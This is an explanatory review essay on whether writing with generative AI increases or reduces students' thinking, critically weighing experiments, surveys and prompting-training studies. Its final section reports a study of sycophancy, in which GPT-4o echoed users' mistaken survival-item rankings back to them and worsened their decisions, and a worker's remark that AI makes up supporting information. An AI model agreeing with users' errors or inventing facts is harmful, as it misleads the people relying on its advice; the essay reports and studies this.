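The students who used ChatGPT improved their essays more than any other group, including those who had one-on-one help from an expert. Part of the reason may be that everyone could see the marking criteria, and Fan and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT is particularly good at helping people meet stated criteria. They also saw some participants get around the restrictions by copying ChatGPT's example sentences into their essays.

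The better essays didn't come with greater gains in knowledge. Students took a ten-question test on AI in education before and after the task, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups' gains. Another ten questions, on AI in healthcare, tested transfer, the ability to apply what one has learned to a different setting, and the groups did almost equally well.

This result is awkward for teachers, who normally treat a better essay as a sign that the student has learned more. But it doesn't show that ChatGPT reduced learning, since the people who used it knew as much at the end as those who had worked alone. The experiment also wasn't well suited to finding such a loss. Everyone had done two hours of reading and writing before the groups received different help, so they had probably already learned much of what the tests measured. With about 30 people in a group and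 only ten questions in a test, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

The claim about metacognitive laziness comes from a different part of the study. Fan and colleagues logged keystrokes, mouse movements and page views, and interpreted them as signs of mental activity. For example, they counted opening and scrolling through the instructions or marking criteria as "orientation". During revision, ChatGPT users tended to move between the chatbot and their essays. Students who worked alone or with a human expert moved more often between revising and the reading material. Fan and colleagues define metacognitive laziness as depending on AI to monitor and direct one's learning, which learners should do themselves, and they see signs of it in this pattern.

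The simple counts give the term little support. ChatGPT users looked at the instructions and criteria more often than students who worked alone, and the researchers found no difference between the groups in planning or monitoring. The log also classed conversations with ChatGPT as "other", so if a student evaluated the essay by asking ChatGPT whether a paragraph answered the question, this wouldn't have been recorded as evaluation.

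"Laziness" is also an odd word for students who reported trying as hard as everyone else. On a motivation questionnaire, ChatGPT users averaged 3.86 for effort and importance, compared with 3.79 for students who had no help, a difference too small to mean anything. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no well-developed measure of metacognitive laziness. They observed a change in where students turned for help. This could become a bad habit, but an hour is too short to show whether it would.

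Later writers have sometimes overstated what the experiment shows. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) cites a randomised study, apparently this one, as evidence that "frequent use" can foster metacognitive laziness in undergraduates and that offloading can reduce students' intrinsic motivation. But Fan and colleagues' participants had ChatGPT for a single hour, nearly half of them were not undergraduates, and the groups did not differ in motivation. The article's main distinction, between performing better and learning more, is better supported, and the experiment's essay scores and knowledge tests illustrate it well.

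### Trust and routine use

Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics at five North American universities in 2025 to find out whether regular users of AI think less in general. They kept 299 of the 392 responses after removing incomplete and careless ones. The students rated their agreement with statements about their trust in generative AI, their use of it for coursework and three habits of mind: reflection (keeping track of whether one understands), the need for understanding (wanting to know why an answer is right) and critical thinking (questioning evidence and considering alternatives).

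The more routinely students used AI, the less reflection, critical thinking and need for understanding they reported. The link was strongest for reflection, with a standardised coefficient of −0.66. This means that a student whose AI use was one standard deviation above average would score about two-thirds of a standard deviation below average on reflection. The coefficient was −0.41 for critical thinking and −0.21 for the need for understanding. Students who trusted AI more also used it more (0.64), and their greater use accounted for most of the connection between trust and the three habits.

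The researchers were surprised that students who enjoyed technology, tolerated risk and felt confident with computers were among the most affected. These students used AI more, and through that use they reported less reflection, need for understanding and critical thinking. The pattern was about the same for beginning and advanced students, and for people with more and less experience of AI. If Choudhuri and colleagues are right, the technology enthusiasts in Iowa State's optional course may have had to unlearn a good deal of how they used AI.

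The survey's main weakness is that it can't separate cause from effect. Students who already disliked effortful thinking may have taken to ChatGPT more eagerly, or a heavy workload may have led students both to use AI and to stop reflecting. The researchers' statistical model assumes that AI use influences thinking habits, and answers collected at a single point in time can't confirm that direction. Choudhuri and colleagues say plainly that they report associations, although elsewhere they often write that AI use "affects" thinking.

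Like the Iowa study, the survey relies on self-report. Students have less reason to please a teacher when answering a ten-minute questionnaire than when writing a reflection for a course. But people who seldom monitor their own understanding may judge poorly how often they do it.

The published figures also contain some errors. The 95% confidence interval for the need for understanding runs from 0.09 to 0.34, which can't be right for a coefficient of −0.21. An interval of −0.34 to −0.09 would fit almost perfectly, so the researchers probably left out the minus signs. The interval for the indirect link between trust and reflection is harder to explain, because it runs from −0.54 to −0.45 and excludes the estimate of −0.39. These errors don't overturn the general pattern, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact numbers.

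*PAUSE* (2026), which presents a tool to help people reflect on their offloading, summarises a larger study with similar results. Gerlich studied 666 people and found that those who used AI tools more tended to do worse on critical thinking, especially if they were young. The doubts about cause and effect apply here too.

They apply less to another study that *PAUSE* summarises, an analysis of 3.2 million interactions over ten years with an adaptive tutor (software that adjusts exercises to the learner). After the release of ChatGPT, students spent much less time on problems that AI could answer for them. Differences in personality can't easily explain a change that began at a particular time and affected particular problems. Less time doesn't always mean less thought, but the students also did worse on later supervised tests of what they remembered. This is probably the best evidence that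 many students offload work when they can, although the students were solving set problems, not writing essays.

Choudhuri and colleagues doubt that warnings will change this behaviour. They cite earlier research suggesting that people who know AI can be wrong often rely on it anyway when the answer is quick and easy. If so, students may learn from an exercise like "Create a Fluent Hallucination" that they should check AI's answers, but still not check them.

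These researchers think AI weakens students' habits, but they see some uses of it that might strengthen them. They suggest changing what students gain by delegating. For example, a class might write computer code with AI and then have to repair and adapt it without AI in a supervised session, where a student who had understood nothing would quickly find out. They would also like developers to build educational AI that questions students' assumptions, which is roughly what Anders and Dux Speltz tried to do with their ethics tutor.

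### Writing as the thing being taught

Many writing teachers would object to letting AI do students' composing even if the experiments had found no effect. John Warner, a longtime teacher of college writing and author of *Why They Can't Write*, stated the objection on the podcast Teaching in Higher Ed: "Writing is thinking." He added, "When we write, we are both expressing and exploring an idea."

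Suppose a student wants to argue that a city should make its buses free. They write, "Free buses would get people out of their cars because", and then stop, unsure whether people drive because of the fare or because the bus comes every 40 minutes. The essay may need to be about timetables instead. If they had given ChatGPT the original thesis, it could have completed the sentence, and they might never have noticed the problem.

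Anders describes what AI takes over as "surface-level writing". The most serious objection is that trying to write a sentence may be what sends writers back to planning, as can happen in Flower and Hayes's model. If so, students who hand over the sentences also lose some of the planning, even if they mean to keep it. They may still find a gap in their thinking when they read ChatGPT's paragraph, but it is hard to notice without the doubts that writing the sentences might have raised.

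Warner doesn't think schools were doing well before AI arrived, and argues in *Teach Writing, Not Document Production* (2025) that college courses have long focused on getting students to produce generic documents. David Labaree, an education scholar who republished the essay, adds that a grammatical and coherent essay is not the same as writing, because people don't write just to put ready-made ideas on paper.

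The case against AI is weaker for assignments that only ask for five tidy paragraphs. Students could already complete those without much thought, so using ChatGPT takes away less of their thinking. They lose the most when they use it on assignments that were already good. Keeping AI out of a classroom therefore won't do much for students if they go back to filling in a template by hand.

Warner and the Iowa researchers agree that AI is most useful to people who already know how to write, but they differ over what beginners should do. Anders and Dux Speltz had first-year undergraduates learn to write with AI while they were still developing that skill. If students develop it mainly by struggling with their own sentences, it makes more sense for them to learn to write before using AI.

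Some evidence supports waiting to use AI until after trying the work alone. In earlier research on software engineering students, Choudhuri and colleagues found that AI helped those who had made an attempt and got stuck, but caused trouble for those who used it before they understood the basics. Kosmyna suggested something similar after seeing brain connectivity rise in people who wrote alone first and used ChatGPT later, though that result comes from the doubtful fourth session.

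The argument for waiting is strongest for children, who have the most still to learn. In September 2026 the two largest US school districts announced restrictions on students' use of generative AI, with New York City's covering elementary and middle schools and Los Angeles's covering all students, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*

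Other teachers are less sure that writing deserves such a special place. In *Writing As Thinking* (2026), a discussion among educators, Anna Mills observed that "There have always been other ways to improve our thinking". The student with the bus essay might have found the same gap in the argument by talking to a friend who drives to work. But an essay requires every student to work through an argument alone, including those who would stay quiet in a discussion. A teacher who lets students have AI do the composing needs another task that requires the same work.

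## Whether students think more or think about different things

The two camps disagree partly about what "more" means. When Anders says that writing with AI demands more thought, this could mean that students put more total effort into an assignment, that planning and judging take up a larger share of their effort, or that each minute of work is more demanding. A student can easily do more thinking in one of these senses and less in another.

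### A worked example

Suppose a student writes one essay alone and another, on an equally hard question, with ChatGPT. All the numbers in this example are invented. Say planning and reviewing take 6 units of mental effort a minute, and composing sentences takes 4.

| | Alone | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 40 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Composing sentences | 100 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Reviewing | 40 minutes | 50 minutes |
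| Total time | 180 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Share of time spent planning and reviewing | 44% | 83% |
| Total effort | 880 units | 510 units |
| Effort per minute | 4.9 units | 5.7 units |

With ChatGPT, the student's total effort falls by 42%, but the share of time spent planning and reviewing nearly doubles, and the average minute takes more effort. Someone who thinks AI reduces students' thinking could therefore be right about this student's total effort, while Anders could be right about how the student's time is divided. The same may be roughly true of the Iowa student whose hours of work turned into minutes.

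A rise in the share of time spent planning and reviewing is weaker evidence of more thinking than it seems, because the share goes up whenever composing takes less time. In the example, most of the student's remaining work with ChatGPT is judgment, but the student spends 75 minutes planning and reviewing, slightly less than the 80 minutes spent when writing alone.

The rise in effort per minute depends on the assumption that composing takes fairly little effort. John Warner, who holds that writing is thinking, would presumably reject that assumption. If composing takes 7 units of effort a minute, because writers discover the problems in their ideas while forming sentences, effort per minute falls from 6.6 to 6.2 when the student uses ChatGPT.

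Most readers would take the headline "more thought from students, not less" to mean that students think more in total. That is the hardest version of the claim to support, because the extra planning and checking would have to outweigh all the composing that AI takes over. Anders's milder statement, that AI changes the work instead of removing it, requires only that students divide their thinking differently among planning, composing and checking.

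### What each measurement can detect

| Measurement | Total effort | Share spent planning and judging | Effort per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reflections | Only as the student remembers it | Kinds of thinking the student noticed, but not amounts | Only as the student remembers it |
| Thinking aloud | No | A rough picture | Hints, such as hesitation |
| Logs of keystrokes and time | Time, but not effort | Time on each visible activity | No |
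| Ratings of mental effort | Yes, as the student felt it | Only if students rate each activity separately | Only if students give ratings as they work |

Researchers could get closest to an answer by logging students' time and asking them every few minutes how hard they were working, both with and without AI. Anders and Dux Speltz had only written reflections. (EEG does record activity from moment to moment, but brain connectivity is not a measure of effort.)

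Reflections are biased because effort that AI adds is more likely to appear in them than effort that AI removes. A student looking back on a project will remember repeating an instruction that a chatbot kept failing to follow, because that was annoying and took a long time. They are less likely to write about the sentences they didn't have to compose.

BYU's *How to Grade Reflective Writing*, a guide for university teachers, mentions research showing that students are more guarded when they know someone will read and assess their reflections. Students in the Iowa course were writing for teachers who were also the researchers. A guarded student would be unlikely to admit to pasting in ChatGPT's first answer, and would find it safer to describe learning to plan and evaluate. They could do this without lying, by choosing the true experiences that best fitted the course.

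This bias has limits. The same guide mentions research suggesting that regular feedback eases some of the stress of being assessed, and the Iowa students openly complained that refining prompts was exhausting. But their reflections probably overstate how much of the work was planning and judging, and they are very weak evidence of how much work there was in total.

### Ratings of effort

Better evidence about how much thinking people do in total comes from the workplace. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 319 knowledge workers, such as programmers, designers and office staff, who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They described 936 tasks they had done with it and rated whether AI had changed the effort required for six kinds of thinking from Bloom's taxonomy, a list widely used in education that runs from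 recalling facts to evaluating ideas.

Most of the workers' ratings were for less effort. For recalling, understanding, applying, analysing and combining ideas, between 69% and 79% of the ratings were "less" or "much less", and about 5% were "more" or "much more". For evaluation, which included checking quality, only 55% of the ratings were for less effort and 16% were for more.

These results count heavily against the idea that AI increases total effort, at least as people experience it. Lee and colleagues began the survey by showing workers examples of critical thinking, such as checking the tone of an AI-written email or the accuracy of code. Like the Iowa students, the workers had been taught what to look for, but most still reported less effort. Even for evaluation, they reported less effort more often than more effort.

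But evaluation also got easier less often than anything else, so it may well have become a larger share of the remaining effort. The workers' comments suggest that it did. They spent less effort finding information and more verifying it. One lawyer who did so had noticed that AI "tends to make up information" to support whatever point one is making. They also spent less effort solving problems and more fitting AI's solutions to their own circumstances. One participant wrote that "Image generation requires more effort for everything except the actual image generation". *Who Thinks First?* (2026) cites the survey as evidence that generative AI can redistribute mental effort and not simply reduce it. That is fair, although the ratings suggest that AI usually did both.

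Lee and colleagues point out that someone who reports less effort may be doing just as much critical thinking with better support, may have passed the thinking to AI, or may be doing less of it. Some participants also confused an easier task with easier critical thinking, often when they were happy with what AI had given them. The ratings can't distinguish between these cases. Participants said they had thought critically in 59% of the examples and had not in the rest. Some considered the task too trivial, and a sales representative with a daily quota said there wasn't much room to ponder the result.

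The survey probably makes AI look easier than it is for people in general, because anyone who found that it created more work than it saved had little reason to keep using it every week. It also concerns paid work, where the goal is usually to finish the task. Six of the seven researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells AI tools, but a finding that its customers may be thinking less doesn't obviously help it sell them.

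Experiments in which people rated their own writing tasks have had less consistent results. Stadler and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned university students to research the risks of nanoparticles in sunscreen with either ChatGPT or a web search, and to write about what they found. According to ASCD's *When Are AI Shortcuts Bad for Student Writing*, the ChatGPT users found the task much easier, but their answers were less accurate and less nuanced, which suggests that less effort did mean less thought in this case.

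*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes another randomised trial, in which people who relied heavily on AI to write an essay did not report significantly less struggle than others. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of software behind ChatGPT.) They did feel that their essays were less creative and not in their own voice. Participants seem to have chosen how heavily to use AI, so people who were already struggling may have used it more. The trial also measured struggle with a single rating, which can't separate difficulty with the ideas from difficulty using the chatbot.

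### Listening to students as they write

Jeanne Beatrix Law, who teaches English at Kennesaw State University in Georgia, has studied how students write with AI by having them talk aloud as they work, the method Flower and Hayes used. In *College students are writing with AI* (2026), Law describes a pilot study of 20 undergraduates. They had 20 minutes to work on an argument about whether striving for perfection is worthwhile, using AI as they normally would. The researchers recorded their screens and voices, and left the room so the students would feel less observed.

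Many students began by asking AI for ideas or a thesis, then drafted by themselves. One complained that the AI wasn't following the assignment and had it try again. Others went back to their own writing when the AI's suggestions were too generic. Students might have left such small decisions out of a written reflection, since they may make one in a few seconds and forget it by the end of the session.

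Law's slides, *Thinking With Machines*, give preliminary figures for 18 of the sessions. The researchers divided each session into episodes and labelled them by activity. Half of the episodes were planning, 31% were revising, 15% were drafting and 4% were editing. Seventeen of the 18 students did not fully trust the AI, and all 18 adapted what it gave them instead of just copying it.

Planning and revising made up 81% of the episodes of writing with AI, but this is limited support for Anders's milder claim because the figure doesn't measure time. A planning episode could last one minute or ten. The percentages fit a total of 48 episodes, fewer than three per student, so each label probably covers several minutes in which the student did more than one thing. The students also knew they didn't have to finish, which gave them more reason to plan than to edit. And because nobody wrote without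 AI, we can't tell whether 81% is high. Students with 20 minutes to start an essay without AI may also spend most of that time planning.

A larger difficulty is that the label describes the activity, not who did the thinking. A student who asks ChatGPT for three possible theses and picks one is planning, in the sense that the essay is at the planning stage. Picking one takes some judgment, but it isn't the same work as coming up with a thesis alone. A student who said "I used a lot of AI because I was struggling" may have handed over the hardest part of the planning.

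The researchers also rated the "friction" in each student's work with the AI as low for 14 students and medium for the other four. Low friction does not necessarily mean the work was easy, but this does not sound much like the exhausting process that some of the Iowa students described. The task may explain the difference, because a short argument about perfection requires much less of the software than an 85,000-word interactive story.

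Thinking aloud also changes the thinking it is meant to record. People who have to explain what they are doing may make choices more deliberately than they would in silence, and they tend to stop talking when the thinking gets hard. Students who know that a professor will listen to the recording are probably less inclined to have AI write the whole text, even when they are alone in the room. Law advises caution because the group was so small, and is extending the study to 100 students.

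The larger study will look at neurodivergent writers, such as students with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Law writes in *Neurodivergent Students and Generative AI* that early analysis suggests many of them use AI to get their planning out of their heads and to make it easier to organise and start the work. A fall in total effort could be good for these students, because someone who no longer spends an hour trying to begin may have more energy left for the argument.

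### Timing the work

*Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (Christenson, de Langis and colleagues, 2026) did include students who wrote without AI. The researchers randomly assigned 24 University of Minnesota students to three groups of eight. Everyone wrote at least 300 words on whether students should choose subjects that interest them over courses likely to lead to jobs. One group had no AI. Another could send a chatbot up to three prompts and got short replies with general guidance. The third could use a chatbot as much as they liked.

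Students took longer the more access they had to AI, averaging 22.5 minutes without it, 27.8 with limited access and 30.4 with unlimited access. Two consultants from the university's writing centre graded the essays and found no clear difference in quality, with average grades between 88% and 90% in all three groups. The longer times are surprising if one assumes that students use AI to finish sooner. They would support even the strongest version of the headline if time were a good measure of thought.

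Part of the extra time went into longer essays. The students without AI wrote 329 words on average, those with limited access 439 and those with unlimited access 383. Students with limited access took about 6.3 minutes per 100 words, slightly less than the 6.8 minutes taken by those without AI, while those with unlimited access took 7.9 minutes.

Some of the unlimited group's time may have gone to working around the chatbot, which had no memory of earlier messages. The researchers learned this only after the first participants told them. Students who wrote something like "now make it shorter" got confusing answers because the chatbot had no record of what "it" referred to. Explaining everything again takes time and some effort, but it isn't what Anders means by thought. The session was also meant to last about 30 minutes, and most of the unlimited group finished close to that. They may have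 kept adjusting their essays because they had time left and a tool to do it with.

The records of what students did during the session are more useful than the totals. In both AI groups, most students started writing on their own and turned to the chatbot later, often near the end. Both groups asked mainly for help with ideas and arguments. After that, students with limited access tended to ask for major revisions (35% of their prompts), while those with unlimited access asked more often for minor ones (36%), such as a synonym or a better phrase. It makes sense that students with only three prompts would save them for important things. But the limited group sent only about 20 prompts and the unlimited group about 36, so the difference comes from a small number of requests.

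If the pattern holds, students can spend more time with AI while making less important decisions. A student who asks for a fourth synonym is still working and judging the output, but isn't changing the argument. Christenson and colleagues suggest that the unlimited group may have taken longer either because it relied more on AI or because it worked the AI's text into the essay more slowly and carefully. They can't tell which from their logs, because the document history captured only major revisions and missed small changes within sentences. With eight people in a group, the differences in time could also be partly due to chance.

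Other chat logs also fail to show how much students thought. PsyPost's *How college students actually use AI for their writing assignments* describes an analysis of students' conversations with a chatbot during a pilot programme. Most students first asked for help with planning and finding sources, and usually asked for finished text only in the last quarter of the conversation. More than half included no word-for-word AI text in their final drafts. These students were clearly not just asking for finished essays. But a student may ask for help with planning after half an hour of thought or instead of it, and the chat log would look the same either way.

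### Knowledge telling and knowledge transforming

Another approach is to look for signs of thought in the finished essay. The usual theory of what those signs are comes from the psychologists Marlene Scardamalia and Carl Bereiter, who distinguished two ways of writing. In knowledge telling, which is typical of beginners, writers search their memory for things that fit the topic, put them down more or less in the order they come to mind, and stop when they run out. In knowledge transforming, writers move back and forth between working out what they believe and working out how to put it to a reader, and difficulty with one can change the other.

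In an essay about advertising, a knowledge teller might write one paragraph saying that advertisements inform people, another that they manipulate people, and a third that they pay for television. A knowledge transformer would get stuck on the transition between the first two paragraphs, because it isn't obvious how the same thing can inform and manipulate. To write the transition, they would have to decide when advertising does each, and they would end up with an opinion they didn't have before.

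In *AI in the Writing Process*, Siddiqui, Feliciano and colleagues (2025) used this distinction in an experiment with 90 undergraduates, who wrote an essay on advertising from a set of sources. Thirty used a plain text editor, 30 used the editor with an AI chatbot, and 30 used Script&Shift, a program that some of the researchers had designed earlier. Script&Shift lets writers build an essay in separate pieces and rearrange them, with different AI assistants for tasks such as brainstorming, adding detail and giving feedback. The chatbot and Script&Shift ran on the same AI model, so any difference between those two groups should come from how students worked with it.

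Two raters labelled passages in the essays. They counted copied or paraphrased source material as knowledge telling. They counted a passage as knowledge transforming if it drew an inference from a source, questioned it or combined it with another.

Essays written with Script&Shift contained more analysis than essays from either of the other groups. They also contained more evaluation than the chatbot essays and, judging by the test statistic, less copying and paraphrasing, though these two results were weaker. The groups did not differ significantly in how often students combined sources, elaborated on them or applied them to the real world. The researchers did not report that the chatbot group did worse on these measures than students with no AI. Scores for overall quality varied too much within each group to show a difference between the three.

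The students' sense of control differed far more between tools than their essays did. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated it 6.6 with Script&Shift, 5.8 with the plain editor and 3.3 with the chatbot. Yet the chatbot users gave an average rating of 6.1 to the statement that their essays kept their original voice, and nearly the same to the statement that AI had not replaced their writing. These ratings are hard to reconcile, but perhaps the students were annoyed with the chatbot and had used little of what it wrote.

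Siddiqui and colleagues give good reason to doubt that "writing with AI" has a single effect on thinking, since results differed between programs that used the same model. Their measure is also closer to what teachers care about than minutes or ratings are. But the raters could see only the text, and AI can write analysis too. Students who used Script&Shift's AI features more tended to produce essays with more signs of knowledge transforming. The researchers see this as some support for a link between active use of the program and deeper thinking, but one would expect the same pattern if the AI had supplied some of the analysis. When an essay contains a shrewd objection to one of its sources, the student may have thought of it, recognised it as a good point when the AI suggested it, or simply left in what the AI wrote.

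## Whether training in prompting makes the difference

The Iowa State study had no untrained students, so it can't test whether training in prompting causes writing with AI to demand more thought. Yet the popular version of the finding is that writing with AI demands more thought if students have been trained. Universities may find this version convenient because arranging a course is easier than enforcing a ban.

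### The missing comparison

If training in prompting makes the difference, trained students should think more when they write with AI than when they write alone, and untrained students should not. Testing this takes four groups, because both trained and untrained students have to be compared writing with AI and writing alone. This table gives invented scores for how much each group thinks.

| | Writing alone | Writing with AI |
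|---|---|---|
| Took the course | 60 | 70 |
| Did not take it | 50 | 40 |

In this example, AI adds 10 points of thought for trained students and removes 10 for untrained ones, as we would expect if the benefit depends on training. Anders and Dux Speltz had no such scores, and they studied only students who took the course and wrote with AI. If trained students would have scored 80 writing alone, AI would have reduced their thinking too, and their reflections might have read the same.

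A university could fill in the table fairly cheaply by inviting applications for the course and drawing lots, so that half the applicants take it this year and half next year. Because everyone would have applied, enthusiasm for AI couldn't explain a difference between the groups. Both groups would write some assignments with AI and some without, while researchers tracked their time and effort.

The lottery would show whether the course works, but not which part of it is responsible for the effect. Besides taking lessons in prompting, the Iowa students wrote regular reflections and had two attentive teachers, a semester of practice, and presumably a grade. Reflection is the most serious rival explanation, and researchers could check it by having another group write the same reflections without the lessons. The teachers' attention is harder to match, because the comparison class would need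 teachers as keen on another method, such as revising by hand, as Anders and Dux Speltz were on AI.

Grades probably explain less. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which people could consult an AI model that was usually wrong on the questions. Paying them for accuracy raised the share of correct answers from 9% to 16%, still well below the 27% that people without AI got right. But a grade may matter more to a student than a payment does to a volunteer, and a teacher can grade the process as well as the answer.

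Practice without teaching doesn't seem to protect users much from weaker habits of thought. Choudhuri and colleagues found much the same link between heavy use and such habits in experienced users as in new ones. Someone who uses a chatbot every week may still learn unaided that vague requests get bland answers.

### A tutorial in Liverpool

Parsons, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *Improving AI prompt literacy*, tested a short lesson on its own, outside a course. They gave half of 90 students at the University of Liverpool an online tutorial on writing prompts and evaluating the results. All the students then had 40 minutes to try any of 19 tasks with an AI tool, such as planning an essay, fixing broken computer code or making revision flashcards. The researchers recorded the students' screens and voices.

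The tutorial taught students a method called CLEAR, which is to be clear and specific, lay out the context, experiment with different tools and formats, adjust the prompt, and review the output critically. The researchers scored how closely each student followed this method and ranked all 90 scores. According to the team's case study, *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the average rank was 59.88 for students who took the tutorial and 31.12 for those who didn't, so a student picked at random from the tutorial group would outscore one from the other group about 82% of the time. The tutorial group wrote better-structured prompts and was also more likely to evaluate the output critically.

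That is a large difference, but it isn't certain that the tutorial caused it. The researchers picked participants at random from the 1,078 volunteers counted in their data notes, *Prompt to Perfection*. This makes the participants more like the volunteers as a whole. To make the two halves alike, the researchers also needed to choose at random who got the tutorial, and the case study doesn't explain how they chose. Many of the invited students also never came, so the team had to schedule 198 to get 90, each of whom received a £20 voucher.

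Even with perfect assignment to groups, the test would have been an easy one for the training to pass. Students took the tutorial just before the tasks, and the researchers scored them on the method it had taught. The result shows that students can follow instructions they have just read, but not whether they would still follow them a month later with an essay due. After each task, the researchers also asked everyone how satisfied they were with the output and why, so even the untrained students had to do some evaluating that they might not have done at home.

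The students rated their confidence with AI when they volunteered, but these ratings were almost unrelated to how well they followed the method (the correlation was 0.128, too weak to distinguish from chance). A teacher therefore can't find the students who need training by asking who feels unsure. Training might even widen the gap between confidence and performance. *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, from Neuroscience News, reports research in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than novices did.

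### Prompting for answers and prompting for learning

Most lessons in prompting teach students to get better output. A student who learns to get a polished draft with one request has become better at prompting but may well think less. *Can Prompting Be Taught?* reports that students who received guidelines for writing prompts were more satisfied with the results and found prompting less difficult. This is nearly the opposite of the Iowa students' experience.

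Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026, *Bridging GenAI policy and practice*) taught students from an introductory programming course at the University of Toronto Mississauga to write prompts meant to help them learn. A student whose program prints the wrong number would normally paste in the code and ask for a correction. Under the researchers' method, the student tells the AI to act as a tutor, states their own level, describes the problem and where they are stuck, tells the AI not to reveal the solution, and specifies how it should teach, for example through a series of hints. The Iowa course's ethics tutor was similar, but the teachers had written its prompt.

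The researchers randomly assigned all 1,024 enrolled students to one of four lessons. The first group got the shortest lesson, a two-sentence reminder to use AI as a tutor and not as a shortcut. The second read comics about a student who prompts well. The third built prompts by choosing each part from three options, and the fourth did the same but also wrote each part in their own words, with automated feedback. To measure the effect, the researchers had students write prompts to help an imaginary classmate who was stuck, at the start of the semester, straight after the lesson in week 8, and during the final exam in week 13.

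| Lesson | Median time | Gain straight after | Gain at the exam | Final exam score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sentence reminder | 1 minute | 8 points | 6 points | 67.2% |
| Reading examples | 3 minutes | 39 points | 15 points | 70.8% |
| Choosing the parts | 11 minutes | 45 points | 17 points | 69.1% |
| Choosing and writing the parts | 37 minutes | 51 points | 24 points | 71.0% |

The gains are in prompting scores out of 100. All four groups began at about 24, although AI use among students was already nearly universal, so everyday practice had evidently not taught them much about prompting for learning. Because the groups took the same course over the same weeks, practice can't explain why students who wrote their own prompts improved so much more than those who read two sentences. This is the best evidence that teaching changes how students prompt. Only 431 students completed every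 stage, but they dropped out at similar rates from each group, so dropout probably didn't cause the differences.

Xiao and colleagues also credit the two-sentence reminder with a lasting improvement, but this claim is much less certain. Every group got some kind of lesson. Seven weeks passed between the first test and the reminder, and students could have gained 8 points in that time without it.

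The trial didn't directly measure whether students applied their training in everyday coursework, which is the evidence the training claim most needs. It measured whether they could write a good prompt when asked, using a scoring scheme based on the method they had been taught. Students who know how to ask for hints may still prefer answers, and the researchers acknowledge that students may go back to asking for answers in everyday coursework. By their own account, students in every group used AI for learning more than once a week on average, but those with the most training didn't do so more often than those who had only read the reminder. Final exam scores didn't differ significantly either, though an effect on a whole course's exam would have been surprising from a lesson that took 37 minutes at most.

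### Whether trained students check more

A French study of younger students came closer to measuring thought. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave 76 pupils aged about 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how AI works, how it fails and how to question its answers. Two days later these pupils and 40 others solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but the researchers didn't tell the pupils that half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

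Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the defective prompts, compared with 66.7% for the others. When they accepted one, they were about twice as likely to ask a follow-up question (59.2% against 27.9%). They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were right, and their own final answers scored modestly higher. None of the workshop's exercises used the science problems, so the pupils had to apply a general habit of questioning to new material.

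This study does have an untrained comparison group, and it behaved differently in the way the training claim predicts. Some other explanations are still possible, because the school's timetable determined which classes attended the two-hour lesson. The comparison pupils also got no other lesson in its place, so those who attended may partly have been responding to the attention, or guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Two days is also a short time for a habit to last.

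Clerc and colleagues also gave pupils questionnaires about their views of AI and their metacognition. The answers didn't reliably predict what the pupils did or how well they scored. This is a problem for any study that relies on students' descriptions of their own thinking, though a reflection on a finished project contains more detail than a set of ratings.

Training that only tells people to be careful seems to do much less. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned students in their last year of high school either to read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and its proper use, or to a control group. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. Overall, they adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions. Reading the text didn't significantly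 reduce this share, and it made students more likely to ignore correct suggestions. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, from the German research centre TRR 318, reports a similar result. People classified images with help from an AI whose advice got worse over time, and urging them to be sceptical tended to make them perform worse.

Scepticism alone doesn't help anyone tell a good answer from a bad one. The French pupils had practised on real answers, predicting whether a prompt would work and fixing it when it didn't. Students in Toronto who wrote their own prompts also retained more than those who read examples. On this evidence, Anders and Dux Speltz were right to build their course around exercises, and a university that replaced the course with a page of advice shouldn't expect the same results.

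Prompting may not be the best skill to practise. Hou, Zhu and colleagues, at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, tested training in critical thinking, with structured discussion and mentoring by AI, in a course where students worked on open-ended problems. Among 226 participants, those who had the training used AI more thoughtfully, adopted less of what it wrote and produced more creative solutions than a comparison group, but they didn't report significantly better critical thinking. If the researchers had relied on students' self-reports, as Anders and Dux Speltz did, they might have concluded that the training had failed.

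In *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026), students' AI literacy predicted how they relied on AI, while their motivation was the main predictor of how heavily they relied on it. These are associations, but they suggest that a course can make students more critical users of AI without getting them to write more of their essays themselves. Total thought could therefore still fall even if the training worked.

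### Knowledge of the subject

Students also need something to check the AI against. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied what happens when people bring their own mistakes to a chatbot. Sycophancy is AI's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Sixty adults with little experience of chatbots ranked items by their usefulness in imaginary survival situations. They discussed the ranking with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, and then made a final decision.

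People who began with better rankings got better advice. When people began with wrong items, the AI tended to recommend some of them back, and the more of their errors it repeated, the worse their final rankings were. For example, if a stranded hiker wrongly puts a compass near the top of the list, the AI may recommend one too. The hiker will probably take this as confirmation, although the AI may have included the compass only because the hiker had mentioned it.

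All participants watched a video about AI that included a warning about sycophancy. Some then got general tips on clear prompting, and the rest learned ways to prevent sycophancy, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism. The sycophancy training made the AI much less likely to put a wrong item in the same position as the user had. But it didn't reduce the share of errors that the AI repeated or make the final rankings more accurate. Both groups had some training, so the experiment can't show how prompting lessons compare with none. It does suggest that better prompts don't easily make up for not knowing the subject.

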